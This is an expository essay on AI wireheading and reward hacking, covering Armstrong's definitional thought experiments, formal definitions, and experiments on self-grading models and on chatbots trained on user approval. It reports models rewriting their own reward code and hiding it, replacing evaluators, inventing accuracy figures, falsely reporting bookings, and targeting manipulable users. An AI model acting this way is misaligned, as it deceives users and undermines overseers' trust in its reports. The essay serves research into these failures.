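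A learned model may not contain a suitable node. An agent's internal picture of the world is hard to read, may change as the agent learns, and may not clearly separate the camera from everything else. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the reward function on that internal picture with continuing human feedback, so that the two develop together. The agent could then have an incentive to tamper with the feedback, so the designers would also need one of the remedies for feedback tampering.

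An agent that judges plans by its current reward function will pursue that function even if it is bad. If the user had set r to 1 by mistake, the robot would deliver all the rocks without changing any settings. Hibbard's 2001 machine could likewise never interfere with its smile recogniser and still cover the galaxy with tiny faces. Opryshko and colleagues say the same of CoastRunners, where their check will not reject a policy of hitting the same targets over and over once the agent has learned that doing so is good. A commenter on *Clarifying wireheading terminology* pointed out that an agent's current values might even favour tampering. For example, a system built from a language model might give a high rating to a plan to type a command that would make it feel amazingly good.

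## A weather AI told to raise air pressure

The causal diagrams show where an agent could tamper with its reward, but only after someone has decided which node is the world and which is the measurement. In *Defining AI wireheading*, Armstrong looks for a definition that doesn't depend on any particular diagram. He imagines an AI that controls the weather and earns reward for increasing air pressure. It might do any of the following:

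1. Rewrite its internal reward counter.
2. Modify the wire that feeds the counter.
3. Threaten the people who decide what to put on the wire.
4. Take control of the world's barometers and set them to show high pressure.
5. Build a small dome around each barometer and pump in extra air.
6. Fill the atmosphere with carbon dioxide.

Armstrong considers the first five to be clear cases of wireheading. The last would be a terrible way to carry out the task, but it would actually raise the pressure, so he calls it an alignment failure and doubts that it is wireheading.

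The last two plans differ enormously in scale. Raising the pressure by 1% in a dome that holds a cubic metre of air takes about 12 grams of extra air, so doing this for 100,000 barometers would take a little over a tonne. Raising the pressure of the whole atmosphere by 1% would take about 50 trillion tonnes of gas. If the gas were carbon dioxide, that would be about 15 times as much as the atmosphere holds now.

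### A narrow measurement channel

Armstrong's definition starts from an intended goal G, which need not be written down. An agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards G, it manipulates a narrow measurement channel meant to measure G, and the channel then fails to measure G. A channel is narrow if it is much smaller than what it measures.

The small domes show why the definition doesn't require a false reading. A barometer inside a dome correctly measures the pressure around it, but the air there no longer resembles the air elsewhere. Armstrong therefore counts the barometers' immediate surroundings as part of the channel, along with the statements of the people the AI threatens.

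Many papers, including some of Armstrong's, define wireheading for one specific situation, often with a causal diagram. Under a typical definition, an agent wireheads if it changes the measured value without changing the thing being measured. Armstrong accepts these definitions within their limits, but they don't cover every example. A diagram with a single node for air pressure can't show that the pressure is high inside the domes and normal outside them. His own definition doesn't specify the channel in advance, so whoever applies it has to judge whether some part of the situation usefully fits the description of one.

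By contrast, Armstrong finds a 2012 definition from the forum LessWrong too general, because it covers almost every case of Goodhart's law. It says that an agent is wireheaded if it systematically exploits a discrepancy between its true utility, calculated from reality, and a substitute utility, calculated from its model of reality. This can even cover the carbon dioxide plan, if the agent's model doesn't record which gases the air contains and the agent therefore can't tell the new atmosphere from the one people wanted.

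One commenter proposed that wireheading happens when training leaves an AI with a goal that involves its own workings. The commenter listed several goals an AI might learn when trained to raise air pressure. Thicker air blocks more cosmic radiation, so the AI might learn to protect the ground from radiation, and then surround the Earth with an iron shell. If it learned to value high pressure near every barometer, it might destroy all the barometers but one and drop that one into the core of Jupiter.

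Even a perfect definition of wireheading might achieve little, as the iron shell example shows. Designers could use Armstrong's definition to reject the goals about barometers and reward counters, but they would still be left with the goal of blocking radiation, because it concerns the whole planet.

### Domes of every size

A single dome around the planet would not be wireheading, since it would raise the pressure everywhere people live. Armstrong points out that the small domes could grow and merge until they formed this large one. There is no obvious size at which the AI stops wireheading, so some cases must be ambiguous.

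A commenter replied that no reasonably simple utility function would favour medium-sized domes. Even a gradual change in an agent's goal may make its best plan jump from small domes to a single large one.

A constructed example supports this. Let x be the share of the Earth's surface that the AI covers with domes. It gets a fixed value m for covering all the barometers, a value of wx for raising the pressure of the air under the domes, and pays a cost of cx to build them. Its total is

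m + (w − c)x.

If w is less than c, the AI builds the smallest domes that cover the barometers. If w is greater than c, it covers the planet. Medium domes are never better than both alternatives.

But this result assumes that every square kilometre costs the same to cover. If materials become scarcer as the AI builds, the cost might instead be cx². The total is then m + wx − cx², which is highest at x = w/(2c), so the AI would cover half the planet if w equals c. A simple goal can also favour medium domes directly. If people wanted higher pressure only in cities, a dome over each city would give them what they asked for.

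The reply is more useful to designers sorting goals than to those judging actions. "Raise the barometer readings" and "raise the pressure of the atmosphere" are clearly different goals, even though an agent could take many actions that fall between them. In both sorting goals and judging actions, Armstrong wants clear examples on each side and accepts that some cases will be hard to classify.

### The same trick in a larger game

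Armstrong's view that the CoastRunners agent was probably not wireheading depends on how simple the game is. He would be more inclined to call the same behaviour wireheading if it occurred in a small part of the city-building game SimCity. SimCity's score is supposed to reflect tax revenue, population, amenities and much else, so an agent going round in circles for points would be using a channel that is narrow compared with the goal.

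With this comparison, the definition depends on what people meant the score to cover. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a related difficulty in classifying reward hacking, which can involve a flawed scoring rule or an environment that lets the agent bypass the challenge. The boundary between the two is necessarily fuzzy, because the rewards and the limits of the environment specify the task together. In CoastRunners, for example, designers could either award points for finishing the course or stop the targets from reappearing.

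Schools provide similar intermediate cases. Armstrong says that teaching to the test is not wireheading "except in extreme cases". Suppose a school obtains the exam paper early and has its pupils memorise 40 answers. The pupils learn something and write the answers themselves, but their marks no longer show how well they know the rest of the subject. This seems closer to a medium dome than to ordinary drilling or a forged mark.

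### A sketch of the missing formula

In 2022, Armstrong hoped to find a formula that would replace these judgments by separating a small captured measurement from a much larger goal, and he gave it 40% odds. He said on AXRP that if he found it, he would add it to his definition of value extrapolation, which is concept extrapolation applied to the concepts that people's values depend on.

Armstrong didn't give a formula, so this is only a sketch of what one would have to measure. A formula would need a way to count how much of the world something affects. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), an earlier paper by Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, offers a starting point. They propose describing the world through a huge number of characteristics, under the heading "Twenty billion questions", and checking how much an AI changes the probabilities of the answers. They wanted to prevent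 an AI from having large effects, but the same questions could show whether a goal is suspiciously small.

Take a candidate goal g that fits the training data. Let T(g) be the number of answers that usually changed along with g during training. Let C(g) be the smallest number that an agent would have to change to achieve g fully. The ratio

n(g) = C(g) / T(g)

is then a rough measure of narrowness. Designers would reject a goal if its ratio was far below one.

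Suppose the questions concern the pressure in 10 million parcels of air and the readings of 100,000 barometers, all of which rose together during training. T is then 10.1 million for every candidate. High pressure throughout the atmosphere requires changing 10 million answers, so its ratio is about 0.99. High readings require changing only 100,000, so their ratio is about 0.01. The ratios differ even though the formula doesn't include why people wanted higher pressure.

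This success depends on the choice of questions. If the designers asked 100 questions about each barometer, such as which parts of its display were lit, and every answer changed with the reading, the readings would also account for 10 million answers. The two goals would seem to have equally large effects. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* acknowledges that designers have to choose the characteristics with care, and to choose sensibly here they already need some idea of what matters.

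### A patient's temperature and every screen on Earth

The sketch has worse problems when the intended goal is small. Suppose a hospital asks an AI to bring down one patient's fever. Fifty questions describe the temperature of different parts of the body, and 50 describe the thermometer, the monitor and the medical record. All 100 answers usually change together. A normal body temperature and a normal set of readings both have a ratio of 0.5, so the formula doesn't distinguish treating the patient from putting ice on the thermometer, although the difference is obvious to any nurse.

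A large enough capture would lead the designers to reject the goal they wanted and keep the wireheaded one. Suppose people want higher pressure over one valley, and the AI's reward depends on the readings shown on every screen on Earth, which were correct during training. If there are 1,000 parcels of air in the valley and five billion screens, the goal of high pressure in the valley has a ratio of about one in five million, while the goal of high numbers on the screens has a ratio of almost one.

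Measuring size by the length of the shortest description instead wouldn't separate "show 1,030 on every screen" from "raise the pressure in the valley to 1,030", because the two instructions are about equally short.

The last part of Armstrong's definition handles both counterexamples better. After the AI puts ice on the thermometer or takes over the screens, the measurement no longer tracks what people wanted to measure. This suggests a test based on what the measurement depends on, regardless of size. A reader of one of Armstrong's earlier essays similarly proposed that an agent wireheads when it sets its reward function to the maximum and makes it insensitive to changes in the outside world.

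A general version of the test could compare what causes a reading before and after the AI acts. If the reading used to depend on the patient's body and now depends only on an ice pack, the AI has captured the reading. The small domes also fail this test, because the barometers inside them no longer respond to the air outside.

However, successful control also removes dependence. People install heating so that a room's temperature depends much less on the weather, and a vaccine makes the number of measles cases depend less on how many infected travellers arrive. To distinguish heating and vaccines from the thermometer on ice, the designers have to specify that body temperature is the goal, while the weather and the travellers are disturbances. The test also misses an AI that adjusts every barometer to read 10% too high, because the readings still rise and fall with the pressure.

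### The inspector's button

*Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* (Armstrong, 2019) gives a reason to expect counterexamples to any such formula. In its example, a person is supposed to press a button when an AI seems to be behaving well, and the button alone determines the AI's reward. The AI tricks the person into pressing it. If the person is there to test the AI, this is a clear case of wireheading.

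Now suppose the person is a meddlesome government inspector. The designers want him to press the button so that he will go away. The AI runs the same software and tricks him in the same way, but this time it does what the designers wanted.

If the AI's software, beliefs and causal connections are the same in both cases, a purely syntactic definition must classify both the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them.

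Experiments on tampering contain the same ambiguity. In one task used by Opryshko and colleagues, an agent controls a simulated arm and earns more reward as the end of the arm approaches a target. The researchers added a bonus of 50 for keeping the end of the arm inside a small fixed region for 15 steps in a row, and treated pursuing this bonus as tampering. Someone who wanted the arm to hold still in that region could use the same reward.

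One possible solution is to consider what the AI believes about its designers. An AI that knows they want to get rid of the inspector has different beliefs from one that thinks he is a genuine tester. Everitt and Hutter's rule for the chess agent relies on such beliefs. But the AI has to learn what the designers want from something other than the button presses, which are identical in both cases.

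In the comments, Everitt asked whether this was like the view that what counts as an agent depends on the observer's stance. Armstrong said it was, to some extent. The comparison suggests that a definition can depend on an observer and still be useful. Hardly anyone who installs a thermometer wants a high or low reading for its own sake. When designers do want only a score, as in a contest between two AI systems, they usually know it. They could apply a rule against capturing measurements by default and turn it off for a contest. This would give the system a little information about their values, but far less than a full account of what makes life good.

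Armstrong reached a similar conclusion. He had come to believe that low-impact AI and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to accept correction) both require at least a partial specification of human values.

### A rule that contains a value judgment

Three years later, he defended the search for a syntactic formula by comparing it to the clickbait filter that penalises list articles. He would add a formula against wireheading because people don't want their AI to wirehead, so the formula would also contain a value judgment. He didn't think putting that judgment into a rule was inferior, as long as the rule worked.

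This is a good defence against the complaint that the formula isn't neutral. The inspector shows that the formula can't be neutral, but it could still give the right answer in nearly every case designers care about. Designers could also test it against other methods, as Armstrong suggested for his rule against values that reverse for no reason.

The comparison with clickbait also suggests how the formula could fail. Once a filter penalises lists, publishers can remove the numbers and keep writing clickbait. Similarly, if a rule prevents a powerful reward-seeking agent from capturing a small part of the world, the agent has a reason to try to capture a large part instead, such as every screen on Earth. In his more recent essay *value generalisation theory of change*, Armstrong argues more generally that an optimising AI will search the edge cases of its goals, where its nominal score no longer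 matches the desired result.

The formula should therefore work better on candidate goals than on the plans of an agent that already wants the wrong thing. A list of goals that fit some training data may contain mistakes, but no agent has chosen them to get past the filter. Designers would still have to apply the formula before the system adopted one of those goals.

### Formal definitions that start from the true reward

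No formula of the kind Armstrong described in 2022 appears to have come out since. Researchers do have formal definitions of reward hacking, but these take the true reward as given. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out the best-known one, from a 2022 paper by Joar Skalse and colleagues. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that a policy π can expect under the first of two reward functions, and J₂(π) the total under the second. The pair is hackable if there are two available policies, π and π′, for which

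J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π) < J₂(π′).

A proxy reward function is hackable if it and the true reward function rank some pair of policies in opposite ways. *Repairing Reward Functions* calls this definition particularly strict. An unhackable proxy must never rank a policy above one that is truly better.

Under a later definition by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, a policy hacks the proxy if it does better than a single reference policy on the proxy but worse on the true reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the choice of reference policy is a free parameter.

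That choice matters for the domes. Suppose the weather AI has these options, with pressure in hectopascals:

| Plan | Rise in average reading | Rise in actual average pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Raise the pressure honestly | 5 | 5 |
| Build small domes | 50 | 0 |

By Skalse's definition, the readings are a hackable proxy because the domes produce higher readings than the honest plan but lower actual pressure. By Laidlaw's definition, the domes are a hack if the reference is the honest plan, but not if the reference is doing nothing, because the domes leave the atmosphere no worse than before.

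Neither definition separates wireheading from other reward hacking. If the true reward is for pleasant weather, filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide counts as a hack too. If the designers only wanted high readings, the two columns of the table would be the same, and neither definition would count the domes as a hack, as with the inspector's button.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* also describes an attempt to use less information about values. The researchers first considered a benchmark based on how well people would fare if a maximally competent agent pursued a goal unrelated to their preferences. They abandoned it because it depended on facts about the environment that are not obvious, such as what that agent would be likely to achieve. Like the sketch above, it replaced a difficult question about values with another difficult question about the world.

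Experimenters usually avoid the problem by choosing a task whose correct solution they know. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents received a reward for relieving a simulated internal need and could also relieve it directly. They could gain only a limited total from direct relief, and solving the task was always the best policy. But in both tasks the researchers tried, the agents learned to relieve the need directly and left the task unsolved. The researchers could confidently call this wireheading because they had set the task. A modest penalty for direct relief restored the intended behaviour.

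A follow-up, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), shows how unreliable a formal criterion can be even in such a small world. Training succeeded in all 20 runs when the agent had no way to reset its internal signal, but in only four when it had a reset action. The researchers had decided in advance to call the result "wireheading-like" if performance fell and the agent typically used the reset more than once per episode. The result met this definition, with agents using the reset about 46 to 48 times in a typical late episode.

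But those episodes were long because the agents were failing. Late in training, they pressed the reset on 7.9% of steps, while an agent choosing at random would have pressed it on 14.3%. The researchers therefore called counting resets a weak criterion and relied mainly on the drop in performance.

### Wireheading as a test of generalisation

By 2026 Armstrong had placed the problem within a larger programme on value generalisation, the ability to extend human values correctly to situations new to both people and the AI. In *value generalisation theory of change*, he describes wireheading as a mixture of Goodhart's law and the symbol grounding problem. The AI treats the reward signal as the reward itself, although the signal is only information about the reward, and then gains the power to control the signal.

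He still thinks that people can describe wireheading, and he wants to require any method of generalising values to avoid it. He compares this with numerical methods that limit the total error of a calculation as well as the error at each step. In the dome example, an AI could stretch the meaning of "raise air pressure" from the whole planet to a continent, then a city, and finally the air around a barometer. Each step might look small, but together they would replace the goal.

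This kind of requirement is less ambitious than the 2022 formula. People could use it to reject a bad method even if they had no rule for identifying every case of wireheading. Armstrong has also become more sceptical of formal guarantees. He argues that the most rigorous plans are often the sloppiest, because their proofs hold only while the formal terms match the world. For example, a proof about "pressure" doesn't apply to the domes unless someone has already decided which air counts.

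He also doubts that researchers can divide alignment into separate, simpler problems. His example is an AI that is indifferent to its off button. It won't deliberately stop anyone from using the button, but it might melt the button down to make a commemorative coin. Similarly, a weather AI with a working rule against wireheading would leave the barometers alone, but it might still fill the atmosphere with carbon dioxide to raise the pressure.

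*Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026), a post from August of that year, divides the practical plan into three parts. The AI must recognise when it has entered an unfamiliar situation that affects people's values, work out which features matter there, and reach a good decision, using outside feedback to improve it. Armstrong says an AI can drop a scientific concept when it finds a better one, as biologists dropped the idea of a vital force, but it can't drop suffering from the instruction to avoid human suffering, so it has to redefine and extend the concept.

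Armstrong expects this research to make AI more capable as well as better aligned, so he would prefer people to do it early, while systems are weaker. He favours a company over an academic project because a company can keep dangerous results private. An independent ethics board would own the intellectual property, although he concedes the board would have little real power if employees were ready to take the work elsewhere.

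The plan includes benchmarks for each part, and Armstrong warns that a system may pass them without generalising. His company recreated the old story about the tanks and the cloudy days, and ACE separated the tanks from the darkness of the pictures. But he says a well-trained image recogniser could probably do the same simply because it had seen enough tanks and forests.

He also mentions a warning sign that an AI could check for on its own. If a possible version of its goal suddenly becomes very easy to achieve, that version may be only a proxy. The small domes would show this sign, since they would need a tonne of air instead of trillions of tonnes. A cheap new vaccine might show it too, so the sign is a better reason to stop and ask someone than to reject a plan. For the weather AI, a person could settle the matter by checking a barometer outside the domes.

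## Language models that grade themselves or learn from users' approval

Developers often have a language model judge its own work, which makes the model part of the measurement channel. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises its own answers, and developers turn the criticism into training data. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* tests what happens when the grade a model gives itself is also its reward.

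### When controlling the grade beats doing the task

Africa and Ting begin with a proof. Their agent can't see the true state of the world, and its reward depends only on what it observes. An action is task-focused if it affects the observation only by changing the world, whereas a wireheading action changes the observation directly. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and the proof needs three conditions:

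1. The wireheading action earns an average reward of 1.
2. Task-focused actions earn an average of at most r, which is less than 1.
3. The wireheading action is always available.

Let γ be the value of a reward one step from now, as a fraction of the same reward today. An agent that wireheads at every step earns

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

which is the most any agent can earn. An agent that does the task once earns at most r at that step. Even if it earns the maximum from then on, its total is no more than

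r + γ/(1 − γ).

The two totals differ by at least 1 − r. If honest work earns 0.2, doing the task for a single step lowers the agent's total by at least 0.8.

Since γ drops out of the difference, even an agent that cares only about its next reward should wirehead. Cohen's idea of shortening the period an agent cares about doesn't help here, because wireheading requires no sacrifice and the agent has nothing to learn first. The third condition fails if people notice the wireheading and stop it. The second fails if the agent can do the task perfectly, since honest work then also earns a reward of 1.

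For a language model that grades itself, an action consists of an answer and a grade between 0 and 1, and the grade is the reward. The model therefore gets more reward for nonsense that it grades 1 than for a decent answer that it honestly grades 0.2.

### Grades that rise while the work gets no better

Africa and Ting trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. An automatic measure of word overlap scored the summaries. After each of the 500 training rounds, the learning algorithm made the model's output more likely if the reward was above the recent average and less likely if it was below.

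The researchers compared three arms. In the control arm, the model only did the task, and an outside score set the reward. In the "honest" arm, the model also graded itself, but the outside score still set the reward. In the self-grading arm, the grade the model gave itself was the reward.

When Llama summarised articles in the control arm, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. In the self-grading arm, reward rose to nearly 1.0 while accuracy stayed near 0.05.

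The incentive caused only part of this inflation. On summarisation, grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 in the self-grading arm and by about 0.55 in the honest arm, where inflating them brought no reward. The models were overconfident even without the incentive. Linking grades to reward accounts for the other 0.37 or so, which includes any difference in accuracy between the two arms.

Inflation was much lower for film reviews, at about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that a guaranteed reward is more attractive when the task is ambiguous. A simpler explanation is that a grade can't go above 1, so a model that is right 80% of the time can't inflate its average grade by more than 0.20.

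Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right in the self-grading arm while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting take this as a sign that capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward. But correct answers earned no extra reward in this arm, so it seems more likely that Mistral could already add single-digit numbers and that nothing in the training pushed it to stop.

### What the experiment shows about intent

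The honest and self-grading arms used the same instructions and differed only in whether the grade set the reward. This is good evidence that tying the grade to the reward caused the extra inflation, at least in these two models.

The grade inflation is not evidence that the models understood the link between grades and reward or wanted reward, which is the question Turner and Cohen disagree on. The learning algorithm would also push a program that started by picking grades at random toward higher ones, because high grades earn high rewards. The models didn't have to discover this way of raising their reward or get around any protection against it. To test for intent, researchers could tell a trained model that its grades no longer affect its reward and see whether the inflation stops.

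Africa and Ting conclude that, for models of this size, separating evaluation from reward removes the immediate incentive to wirehead. They warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades for other reasons, for example because people use the grades to decide whether to deploy it. Their experiment doesn't test this.

### Models that alter their own scoring

In an earlier experiment, Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), the model had to do more to gain control of its reward. Researchers trained it in a series of settings that rewarded cheating, starting with flattering users' political views and progressing to altering a checklist so that unfinished tasks looked complete. They then put it in a setting it had never been trained in, where it had a copy of its own code, including the part that calculated its reward.

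The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%), and in seven of those it also altered a file to hide the change. A model without the earlier training never rewrote its reward in 100,000 trials; at the first model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times. Training the model not to flatter users reduced the tampering substantially but didn't eliminate it.

Anthropic emphasised that the setup was artificial. The researchers had deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model it was in training, and given it a private space for planning. For this reason, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) counts the experiment as weak evidence. The experiment shows that a model can progress from flattery to tampering, but not that this would happen in ordinary training.

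By 2025, models that had not gone through such a curriculum were altering their scores. METR, which tests advanced AI, gave OpenAI's reasoning model o3 programming and research tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes o3 replacing the evaluator in one task with a version that always reported success. In another, o3 redefined the equality test so that any answer matched the correct one.

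METR found cheating in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, and in 39 of 128 runs (30.4%) on RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research tasks. The model could read the entire scoring program in RE-Bench, which may have brought cheating to mind and made it easier.

METR's breakdown by task shows that not all of this was tampering. The task with the highest rate of cheating asked for a faster program, and o3 cheated in all 21 runs by calculating the answer in advance and storing it. This exploited a weakness in how the test measured speed but didn't change the timer. On a different task, o3 sometimes overwrote the timer.

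When METR asked o3 whether one of its plans to cheat followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. Changing the instructions made little difference to how often it planned to cheat. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), Joseph Rogero of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reproduces METR's figures for the task with the stored answers. o3 planned to cheat in 80% of 20 runs with the original instructions, 80% when told not to cheat, and 95% when told to use only methods the designer probably intended. With so few runs, the differences could easily be chance.

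These answers show that o3 could recognise cheating, which the agent in CoastRunners could not. They don't show that o3 cheated to get reward, since a model gets no reward for its score in METR's tests. METR attributes the cheating to a habit carried over from training, where cheating had been rewarded. Rogero describes more direct evidence from OpenAI and Apollo Research, who gave o3 the belief that people wanted one thing and the grader would reward another. As training went on, o3 increasingly chose what it believed the grader would reward.

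Other comparisons also suggest that training contributes to reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on office and programming tasks that they could complete honestly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used an exploit in 0% of runs, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%, the highest. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's design and initial training but had much less reinforcement learning, did so in 0.6%. The two models also differ in other parts of their later training, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models and found that training for reasoning raised the rate of exploits by 32% to 170%.

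In one of Thaman's tasks, R1-Zero had to train a small predictive model and report its accuracy. It read the program that checked submissions and worked out that the program never opened the trained model. It then submitted an empty file along with invented accuracy figures. In its reasoning, it described this as prioritizing a valid submission because time was short. Simple protections, such as removing the grader's files from the agent's workspace, cut exploits by 87.7% without reducing success at the tasks.

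More capable models may find ways around such protections. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. Sol hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the tests it would face. METR was trying to estimate how long a task could take a skilled person before Sol's success rate fell to 50%. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR didn't consider either figure reliable.

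Researchers can also misjudge what a model was doing if they look only at its scores. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models text versions of older gridworlds, including the one with the tomatoes and the bucket. GPT-5-mini collected an average reward of 13.26, although its true performance scored only 3.41. This gap is consistent with a model that prefers fake tomatoes, but the instructions did not say the task was to water real ones. In another gridworld, a Qwen model scored very well on accepting shutdown, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the shutdown tile for an object to collect.

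### Training on approval

When a chatbot's reward is its users' approval, a person's opinion takes the place of a scoring program. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a model learns from this kind of reward. Because an experiment on real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical, they had other language models play the users and rate each reply from 1 to 10. They repeatedly trained the chatbot towards its highest-rated conversations and away from its lowest-rated ones.

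The experiments used four types of conversation. Users asked a chatbot therapist about habits such as gambling or drug use, sought advice about trying something harmful for the first time, discussed politics, or asked for help with a booking. The chatbot started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of these conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared after only a few rounds of training.

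A chatbot that learned from users' ratings had to use a booking system that always failed. Users couldn't see the error and gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted it, so it learned to report that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. When acting as a therapist, it learned to encourage the habits that users wanted to continue.

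Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging an addiction, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background notes and gave harmful encouragement only to them.

It is easy to see why so few are enough. Suppose that encouragement raises a gameable user's rating by 5 points and lowers everyone else's by 5. Encouraging everybody would change the average rating by

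0.02 × 5 − 0.98 × 5 = −4.8.

Encouraging only the gameable users would raise it by 0.1. The gain is tiny, but nothing in the reward counts against it.

The notes had described these users as gullible, which might have made them too easy to identify. In a follow-up experiment, the only clue was the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than before.

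#### Safeguards that moved the problem

Mixing in ordinary safety training data did not help much, even when it made up three quarters of the total. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, and in the booking task it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success. But the chatbot then discouraged people from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect.

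Standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely detected the change. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained therapist chatbot scored the same as the original model. This is expected if a chatbot misbehaves only with certain people, because general tests rarely include them.

When the researchers let the chatbot write down its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, which they call motivated reasoning. In rare cases it openly stated a harmful motive. The researchers are cautious about inferring intent from the written reasoning, since it may not be what produces the model's answers.

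These results show that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would do so with real users. The researchers acknowledge that parts of the setup, such as a booking system that never works, were unrealistic. They expect paid raters to be harder to exploit individually than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it.

### The GPT-4o update

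A milder version of this happened in a real product a few months later. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

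The GPT-4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It called this an early assessment and thought the model's memory of past conversations might also have contributed to the flattery in some cases. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

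OpenAI's tests before release had looked good, but none specifically checked for flattery. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, and the company decided to trust them over some expert testers who thought the model felt slightly off. This trial had much the same weakness as the tank researchers' test photographs. Approval had helped to train the model, so users' approval of the result was little evidence that the training had gone well.

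OpenAI then promised to add tests for flattery to its release process, compare models' behaviour with its published principles, and give more weight to experts' impressions. Problems with honesty, reliability or personality could now block a release even if users liked the model. OpenAI did not say that it would stop using approval as a reward, and it still described user feedback as critical.

These checks should catch a model that flatters everyone, but the study by Williams and colleagues suggests that the checks could miss one that manipulates only a few people. The checks also assess how the model behaves, not whether its users are better off months later.

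Learned rewards can also encourage faults other than flattery. Rogero recounts how OpenAI trained a reward model in 2026 to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and several versions of ChatGPT began to mention them excessively.

### Captured channel or flawed measure?

Everitt's distinction between tampering and gaming sorts some of these cases easily. The table applies it according to what the model did to raise its score:

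| Behaviour | What it affects | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| o3 replaces the evaluator | The scoring program | Captured channel |
| o3 stores an answer in advance | The program being timed | Flawed measure |
| ChatGPT mentions goblins | The answer | Flawed measure |
| A model gives itself top marks | The reward | Depends on the definition |
| A chatbot reports a false booking | What the user believes | Unclear |
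| A chatbot encourages a gambler | What the user hears and may do | Unclear |

Whether the self-grading model's behaviour counts as wireheading may depend on the definition. Africa and Ting call it wireheading because the model's action sets the reward without affecting the quality of the work. It also fits Armstrong's definition, since a single number is a very narrow channel. But the model did not change how the reward worked. The designers had decided to use whatever grade it wrote, so on Everitt's terms it may only have exploited a bad design.

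A model can also bias the feedback it receives without changing anyone's opinion. In a test by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, a customer service agent has to send each customer a link for rating the conversation. The researchers count it as an exploit if the agent leaves out the link more often for angry customers than for friendly ones. Every rating that arrives is then sincere, but the ratings no longer represent the customers as a whole.

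Williams and colleagues describe everything their chatbot learned as gaming. They would reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to a user, such as new preferences, though they accept that the mathematics allows either description. Their classification is reasonable for flattery but fits the false booking less well, because Everitt's categories also include tampering with the inputs to a reward function. The user still wants a ticket and would give a bad rating if they knew there wasn't one, but the chatbot has given them false information on which to base that rating.

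The classification can also change over time. If a chatbot persuades a hesitant user to try a cigarette and the user enjoys it, the higher rating reflects a real experience. But if the user later becomes addicted and starts to approve of anyone who encourages smoking, the chatbot has changed the standard by which the user judges it.

The gambler's case is harder because the chatbot may not have changed what he wants. He hoped for encouragement, received it and gave an honest rating. Hibbard's rule of judging outcomes by people's earlier views wouldn't help, since the gambler would have approved beforehand too. Approval was a flawed measure if the developers wanted him to be better off, but if they only wanted satisfied users, the chatbot did its job, like the AI that got rid of the government inspector.

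Developers could ask whether a user would give the same rating after learning everything the chatbot knew and did. This test would expose the false booking without requiring a theory of what makes a life go well, but it would not flag a chatbot that encourages a gambler who understands exactly what it is doing and likes it.

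## People and animals with electrodes in the brain

Wireheading takes its name from experiments in which rats, and later people, could stimulate their own brains. Like a gambler who likes being encouraged, they may have got exactly what they wanted and still been badly off.

### What Olds and Milner found

James Olds, who had trained in psychology and had almost no experience of brain surgery, came to McGill University in Montreal in 1953. He meant to place an electrode in a part of a rat's midbrain that helps control sleep. *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015) reports that he missed and hit the forebrain. Olds switched on the current whenever the rat was in a particular corner, and it kept returning there. By giving it a small shock for each step in the right direction, he could steer it almost anywhere. In Olds's account, quoted in *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999), the rat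 then went without food for 24 hours before he put mash at the end of a runway and gave the current halfway along. The rat stopped for the current and never reached the mash.

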